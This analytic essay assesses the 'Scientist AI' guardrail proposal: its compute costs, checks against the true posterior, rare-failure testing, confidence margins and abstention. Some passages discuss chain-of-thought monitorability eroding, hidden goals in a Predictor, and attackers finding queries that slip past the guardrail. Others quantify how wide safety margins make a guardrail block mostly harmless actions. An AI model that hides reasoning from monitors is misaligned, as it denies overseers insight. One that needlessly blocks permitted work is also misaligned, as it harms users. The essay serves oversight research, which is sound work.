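Even the averaged answer, at 43,000 tokens, probably takes little compute compared with MCMC. An MCMC chain that has trouble moving between modes might take 10,000 steps to produce each independent sample. A hundred samples would then require scoring a million explanations, whereas a well-trained Explainer needs to write only a hundred. The 2025 paper's cautious claim about compute per query therefore looks sound for both ways of answering, as long as the Explainer's samples are good.

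Today's language models are a more demanding comparison, but they don't always answer in one pass either. Reasoning models first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. This uses test-time compute, meaning computation used to answer a query rather than to train the model. It partly reverses amortization, because the model works through the problem again for each user instead of relying on what training made automatic. Writing 10,000 tokens for a hard question takes a reasoning model about as much computation as 24 rounds of averaging.

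Averaging would also be faster for the user than a long chain of thought. The rounds don't depend on one another, so 100 chips could run them at the same time. At 50 tokens per second, writing one 200-token explanation takes four seconds, while a 10,000-token chain of thought takes more than three minutes.

For a popular service, the computation spent on queries can soon exceed the computation spent on training. Suppose 10 million people each ask ten questions a day. Before counting any guardrail calls, they would use 45 trillion tokens, the equivalent of the 70-billion-parameter training run, in

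- 440 days with direct answers
- ten and a half days with 100 rounds per question
- about an hour with 25,000 rounds per question

A developer that expects many queries thus has a strong incentive to train for longer if that reduces the computation needed per answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes one form of this tradeoff, in which a smaller model can match a larger one by reasoning for longer, which takes more computation per query. For example, suppose a 35-billion-parameter model needs 4,000 tokens to match what a 70-billion-parameter model does in 1,000. Training the smaller model on the same 15 trillion tokens saves 3.15 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, but each answer takes twice as much computation. The smaller model therefore uses less total computation only if it answers fewer than about 22 billion queries.

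Developers seem to have relied heavily on methods other than better pretraining in recent years. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. OpenAI published its models' perplexities in November 2026. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar perplexities although almost three years separated them. It concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training, the further training that follows pretraining, and from the shift to reasoning models.

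Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have followed the same pattern less extremely. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how fast reasoning models improve when the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model stays the same. On a combined index of benchmarks, they improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Some of that improvement came from better post-training, so the estimate doesn't isolate the contribution of test-time compute, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

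This history makes Scientist AI compare more favorably with language models, since the best of them have needed extra computation at query time too. But it also suggests that amortization may not remove the need for that computation. Companies with enormous training budgets and strong reasons to make answers cheap still found it worthwhile to have their models reason afresh for each query.

### Moving reasoning into the forward pass

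The trend has since shifted in favor of the query-cost claim. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and the gap in perplexity between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 is very large. The comparison is imperfect because a change in tokenization may affect the scores, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that such improvements are central to progress in AI. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other methods mainly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor.

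Better pretraining also seems to let models do more without written reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) found that models with lower perplexity reasoned better without a chain of thought, and that some architecture changes also helped. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, collected further evidence and found the same strong correlation between a pretrained model's perplexity and what its fine-tuned versions can do without written reasoning.

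This is what we would expect from amortization. With better training, a model can do in a single forward pass the steps it once had to write out for each query. This suggests that Scientist AI's direct answer could catch up with its averaged one on many questions. Replacing 100 rounds with one pass saves about 5.9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per query. If training the 70-billion-parameter network for twice as long made that replacement possible, the compute saved would equal the extra training compute after about 1.1 billion queries, or eleven days of the service with 10 million users.

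However, such a developer would have used twice as much compute for training as the language model took, in order to answer each query with little compute. That can be an excellent trade, but proponents claim that an ordinary amount of training is enough to give accurate answers with little compute per query. The evidence shows only that more and better pretraining helps, not how much training a model needs before it can answer directly without averaging. It also concerns how well models solve problems, not how close their probabilities are to the posterior.

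One pass can also do only a limited amount of computation in sequence. In an ordinary transformer, each token goes through a fixed number of layers. If there are 80, a direct answer can involve at most 80 layers of computation in sequence, while a model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can go through 80,000. A looped transformer gets around this limit by sending each token through the same layers several times. According to draganover, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is reportedly such a model. Looping adds steps without adding parameters or written text, but the computation per token rises with the number of loops. With four loops, a forward pass takes about 8 FLOPs per parameter per token, instead of the 2 that the simple rule implies. A single pass still takes less computation in total than a long chain of thought.

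Reasoning that happens inside the network is also harder to check. OpenAI concludes that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent. Scientist AI has the same trade-off between its two modes. An averaged answer comes with the statements behind it, so a person can see that the estimate depended on, say, whether the customer had a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues expect any hidden goals in the Predictor to show up in the Explainer's statements, and so argue that such goals would be hard to conceal. Answering directly takes the least compute, but it gives only a number without these statements, so it would give up part of the safety case for building Scientist AI.

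## Checking how close the network is to the posterior

Developers can check an ordinary language model by computing its loss on text it hasn't seen, since the text contains the correct next token. For most latent statements, they have no correct answer to compare with the network's output. For example, nobody knows the true posterior probability that a customer wants to make a weapon, and amortization was meant to avoid computing it exactly.

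A low training loss doesn't show that the network is close to the posterior, because the loss covers only explanations that the training algorithm has sampled. For example, the network that stopped producing BB had zero loss on everything it still produced. Measuring how far a network is from the posterior therefore takes computation beyond training and answering queries.

### Comparing with known answers

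The most direct check is to give the network problems small enough to solve exactly. With 20 yes/no unknowns, a program can score all 1,048,576 settings and add up the scores, which takes a fraction of a second if a simple formula gives them. If a 70-billion-parameter network has to process 200 tokens to score each setting, one exact answer costs about $41 at the prices assumed earlier, or about $42,000 with 30 unknowns. Checking the network's answer against its own scores would also miss any errors in those scores.

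*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) compared seven language models' answers with exact ones. In one problem, three news sources report on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from the source's track record. The correct probability that the plant will close is 0.307. Across all the problems, the average error in log-odds ranged from 0.34 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which puts the odds off by a factor of about 1.4, to 0.73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Most of the error came from problems that described the evidence with words like "usually" instead of numbers, so some of it reflects different readings of those words.

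Accuracy on small problems doesn't guarantee accuracy on large ones. In the grid experiments by Kim and colleagues, the best sampler found 94% of the modes on the smaller grid but only 19% on the larger one.

For problems too large to solve exactly, a long MCMC run can serve as the reference. Practitioners usually run several chains and compare the variation between chains with the variation within each. If the chains agree, they have probably converged, but they would also agree if they were all stuck in the same mode. In the example of the lawn with the rain sensor, a hundred chains that start at "rain only" could agree for thousands of steps without any reaching "sprinkler only". MCMC is therefore least reliable as a reference on the problems where amortization could help most.

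Running these references also uses up some of the computation that amortization saves. In the earlier example, training took 100 GPU-hours and each MCMC run took one, so the network saved computation only after 100 queries. Checking it against 1,000 MCMC runs would raise that threshold to 1,100 queries.

Simulation-based calibration, described in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow* (Li, Vehtari and colleagues, 2024), needs a simulator but no reference answers. A program draws a hidden value from the prior, simulates data from it, and uses the network to draw, for example, 99 posterior samples given that data. If the network is right, the hidden value is one more draw from the same posterior, so it is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 values. If the network is overconfident, the hidden value falls outside the range of its samples too often, and the ranks pile up at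 both ends.

A network can pass this test without using the evidence. It rains on half of all nights in the lawn model, so a network that outputs 0.50 every morning is perfectly calibrated, though the right answer is 0.71 for wet grass and 0.12 for dry. Li and colleagues therefore also check whether the network's estimates follow the hidden values. Both checks take little computation, but they measure performance on simulated data and don't establish that the answer to any particular real query is right.

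### Checks that use the network's own samples

Where developers can only score explanations, they can try to bracket the normalizing constant, Z. Suppose we draw samples from the network and average log [R(X) / q(X)], where R is the score and q is the network's probability. This average falls short of log Z by exactly the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network from the posterior:

log Z − Σ q(X) log [R(X) / q(X)] = Σ q(X) log [q(X) / P(X | y)]

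The average therefore gives a lower bound on Z. For the objects A, BA and BB, with scores of 1, 2 and 5, the true Z is 8. If the network gives each object a probability of one third, the lower bound is about 6.5. Averaging over samples from the true posterior instead gives an upper bound of 9.8. If the two bounds are close together, the network must be close to the posterior.

Now suppose the network produces A a third of the time, BA two-thirds of the time, and BB once in a billion samples. The lower bound is about 3 and the upper bound is about 1.7 million, so the problem is obvious. But the upper bound requires samples from the true posterior. A simulator provides one for each dataset it generates, because the hidden cause it used is such a sample. Without a simulator, the developers have only the lower bound, and 3 looks reasonable to someone who doesn't know that Z is 8. Some upper bounds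 use only the network's own samples, but they are unlikely to help here because those samples would almost never include BB.

Importance weights, which astronomers use to correct their networks, have the same limitation. Here the weight R(X) / q(X) is 3 for both A and BA. Because the weights are equal, the efficiency is 100%, even though the network misses 62.5% of the posterior.

The weights are much more informative if the network produces every important explanation at least occasionally. Li and colleagues fit a curve to the largest weights to get a number, Pareto k̂, that estimates how much a few samples dominate the total. They treat the reweighted answer as reliable if k̂ is at most 0.7 and there are more than about 2,000 samples. When k̂ is above 0.7, the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical. For Scientist AI, writing and scoring 2,000 explanations of 200 tokens each would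 cost about 16 cents per query, roughly 800 times as much as a direct answer.

How well reweighting works also depends on how the network was trained. Li and colleagues note that training on simulated pairs tends to make a network's samples too spread out, which reweighting can usually correct when there aren't too many unknowns. Methods that minimize the divergence over the network's own samples tend to concentrate on some modes of the posterior, and reweighting can't restore the modes they miss. Scientist AI would be more likely to miss modes where it has no simulator, although training on samples from other sources would help.

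### Do the probabilities agree with one another?

Consistency tests don't require a simulator or known answers. They check, for example, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, and that a candidate is no more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats this kind of coherence as a prerequisite for interpreting a language model's outputs as a posterior.

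For Scientist AI, the most relevant test is whether the direct answer matches the averaged one, and Potash designed his problems to measure this. In the textile-plant problem, one of the sources is careful with probability 0.258. The plant closes with probability 0.114 if that source is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. Combining these gives

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

which matches the direct answer, as it should. Potash asked each model for these probabilities in separate conversations and compared its direct answer with the one implied by its other answers. The table shows average differences in log-odds.

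| Model | Direct answer vs. combined answer | Direct answer vs. exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.50 |

A model can be quite consistent and still be wrong. The two most consistent models had inconsistencies of about two percentage points on average, but their errors were three to four times as large.

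Inconsistency is still a useful warning sign. In every model, answers with a gap above 0.5 had at least twice the average error of answers with a gap of at most 0.1. This is partly because, when two answers to the same question differ, at least one of them must be wrong by at least half the difference. A consistency test can therefore give a lower bound on the error, but not an upper bound.

Potash's results also cast some doubt on averaging as a remedy. Depending on the model, the combined answer was closer to the truth than the direct one in only 39% to 49% of cases. Four of the seven models had inconsistencies that persisted when he reworded the questions, so taking more samples wouldn't remove them. However, none of the models had Scientist AI's training, which is meant to make the two answers agree.

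Real forecasts can also become consistent without becoming more accurate. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) started with a GPT-5.1 forecaster that often violated the rules of probability. The paper measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Moving the forecasts to the nearest consistent values removed every measured violation but improved the score by only 2.8%. When an untrained language model reconciled the forecasts instead, the violations also disappeared, but the score got 4.0% worse.

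The best method was to train a model to reconcile the forecasts by reading the reasoning behind them. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced the violations by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, accuracy improved by only 2.7%, so the gain seems to have come mainly from using the evidence better rather than from consistency itself.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) found that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. But a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes seven of the study's ten checks. When the researchers adjusted a forecaster to do better on one check, it didn't reliably improve on the others or become more accurate.

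*Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites several studies in which training reduced inconsistency. Scientist AI's objective penalizes inconsistency directly, so a well-trained system should do well on these tests. That would be a real improvement, but it would also make the tests less informative, because the network would have been trained to do what they measure.

### Rerunning the doubtful answers

Developers can check each answer the network gives and redo the doubtful ones with a slower method. Li and colleagues tested such a workflow on four statistical problems with 34,526 datasets in total. The workflow first flags any dataset whose summary statistics are further from the training average than those of 95% of the training datasets. It then reweights the network's samples for the flagged datasets, and runs MCMC on any whose k̂ is still above 0.7.

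| Problem | Datasets | Flagged by first screen | Rerun with MCMC | Time for workflow | Estimated time for MCMC alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme values | 1,000 | 48% | 12% | 15 minutes | 85 minutes |
| Yes/no outcomes | 10,000 | 4.8% | 0.6% | 5 minutes | 11 hours |
| Mouse behaviour | 8,526 | 15% | 1.1% | 37 minutes | 37 hours |
| Human decisions | 15,000 | 10% | 4.5% | 11 hours | 193 hours |

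Only 2.7% of the datasets needed MCMC. The whole workflow, including training, took about 12 hours, compared with about 10 days for MCMC alone. This is very good evidence that a trained network can save most of the computation even with the checks included, at least on problems with 3 to 10 unknowns.

The few reruns took 79% of the workflow's time, so the total time depends mostly on how often reruns are needed. For the yes/no problem, the test data came from the same source as the training data, and 4.8% of datasets were flagged, about the expected rate of false alarms. For the extreme-value problem, Li and colleagues deliberately generated test data from a wider range than the training data covered, and the first screen flagged nearly half of the datasets.

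That screen also checks only the data, not the network's answer, so it can miss a wrong answer about an ordinary-looking dataset. Li and colleagues compared a sample of the accepted answers with long MCMC runs. The answers were generally good, though less accurate than those from reweighting or MCMC.

Scientist AI could use a similar workflow, but its reruns might take far more computation. The earlier comparison with MCMC assumed that a slow chain scores a million explanations for each query, which costs about $39 if each explanation takes 200 tokens. Rerunning 2.7% of queries would then add about a dollar to the average cost of a query, compared with a fiftieth of a cent for a direct answer. On questions about people's motives or disputed claims, MCMC may also miss important explanations. Even on Li and colleagues' small problems, MCMC failed to converge on 183 datasets in the time allowed.

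### How many tests rare errors take

The errors that matter most for a guardrail may be very rare, and it takes a great many tests to rule those out. If the network fails on a share p of queries, the chance that it passes n independent tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent tests falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So if n tests produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With one failure, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

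The table shows how many tests this takes and what the correct answers would cost if each came from a $41 exact calculation with 20 unknowns.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests without a failure | Price of the correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | $12,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | $1.2 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | $124 million |

Running the network on three million queries would cost about $600 with direct answers. Obtaining the correct answers would cost about 14 times as much as the $9 million training run in the last row.

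Proofs and program outputs could provide millions of correct answers for much less, because the right probability in these cases is exactly 0 or 1. This is probably the best way for LawZero to test for very low failure rates. But it would establish a low failure rate only for mathematics and programs, not for judgments about a customer's intentions.

A simulator could also generate tests easily, but it supplies outcomes rather than posterior probabilities, and checking a probability against outcomes takes many similar cases. With crude yes/no sampling, it takes about 25,000 cases to confirm, to within about 20%, that events the network gives a probability of 0.1% happen at that rate.

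Even one failure in a million may be too many, since a service that answers 100 million questions a day could then fail 100 times a day. The bound also applies only to queries that resemble the tests. Someone looking for a way around the guardrail will try many queries and use one that works, so the failure rate on random queries is a poor measure of how well the guardrail would resist such an attack. If developers retrained the network to fix the failures they had found, they would also need new tests.

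### Confidence intervals and safety margins

Proponents don't expect the network to be exact, and mainly reply that the system can allow for its own errors. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues distinguish between missing a mode and getting the details of a known mode slightly wrong. For the smaller errors, they propose using existing machine-learning methods to put a confidence interval around each probability, with the guardrail using a stricter threshold when the interval is wide. The intervals are meant to reflect computational uncertainty, which more computation can reduce, but they don't guarantee that the network hasn't missed a mode.

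Claim 4.18 of the 2026 paper states the same idea formally. Suppose the Predictor's error is at most δ on all but a small share β of queries. Then, outside those exceptions, the posterior is between ℓ and h whenever the Predictor's answer is between ℓ + δ and h − δ. This is correct, but Bengio and colleagues give no way to compute δ. Consistency tests can't supply it because they only give a lower bound on the error, and δ is an upper bound.

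Conformal prediction could provide such a bound. For example, the developers could take 999 queries with known posteriors, rank the Predictor's errors on them from smallest to largest, and use the 950th as δ. A new query from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of an error no larger than δ. To limit larger errors to one query in a million, the developers would need about a million queries with known posteriors, so the method doesn't avoid the problem of rare errors.

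The queries where the bound fails also have to be much rarer than dangerous queries. If one query in 1,000 is dangerous, the Predictor could fail on every dangerous query and still meet the bound on 99% of all queries.

The developers might instead use the Predictor to estimate its own accuracy. Bengio and colleagues point out that "the posterior probability of harm is below 1%" is a definite mathematical statement, so the Predictor can assign a probability to it. If that probability is 60%, the system should be cautious. This check needs no extra training runs, but the estimate comes from the same network, and a network that leaves out the weapon explanation may assign the statement a high probability.

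Bengio and colleagues also have a safety argument that doesn't require a value for δ, about Predictors that would cause serious harm through many coordinated errors. They prove that the chance of training producing one is at most the largest share of such Predictors among untrained ones with similar losses, multiplied by the most that training can increase that share as a factor. They expect this product to be small because training never rewards a Predictor for the consequences of its answers. But they acknowledge that neither number can be computed directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a low estimate of the first but not certify it. The argument also doesn't cover harm from uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little computation, which margins are meant to address.

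### What abstaining costs

Abstaining makes the system less useful, and the loss can grow quickly as the margin widens. Suppose an AI agent proposes many actions, and the posterior probability of harm is

- below 0.1% for 90% of them
- between 0.1% and 0.5% for 8%
- between 0.5% and 1% for 1.5%
- 1% or more for 0.5%

The guardrail should block only the last group. Suppose the Predictor's estimates are exactly right, but the developers can't establish this and so add a margin for error. The last column assumes that the guardrail blocks each step of a task independently.

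| Margin | Blocks estimates of at least | Actions blocked | Share of blocks that are needless | Chance of finishing a 100-step task without a block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.5% | 0% | 61% |
| 0.5 points | 0.5% | 2% | 75% | 13% |
| 0.9 points | 0.1% | 10% | 95% | 0.003% |

A chatbot that declined 2% of questions might still be popular, but an agent that rarely finished a long task would be hard to sell. Better checks can therefore be worth a lot of money, even without changing the network, because they let developers use a smaller margin.

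The system could also abstain selectively, for example when its direct and averaged answers disagree. In Potash's tests, rejecting answers where the two differed by more than 0.5 in log-odds would have removed 2 of 130 answers from GPT-6.1 Sol, 4 from Claude Opus 5.5 and 32 from Claude Haiku 5.5. The few answers removed from the better models would have included some of their worst. But even answers with a gap of at most 0.1 had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model.

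Abstaining isn't always safe. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, and say that cases where it carries its own risks need a separate analysis. For example, if a doctor asks whether two drugs are dangerous together and the patient needs treatment within minutes, withholding an answer may harm the patient.
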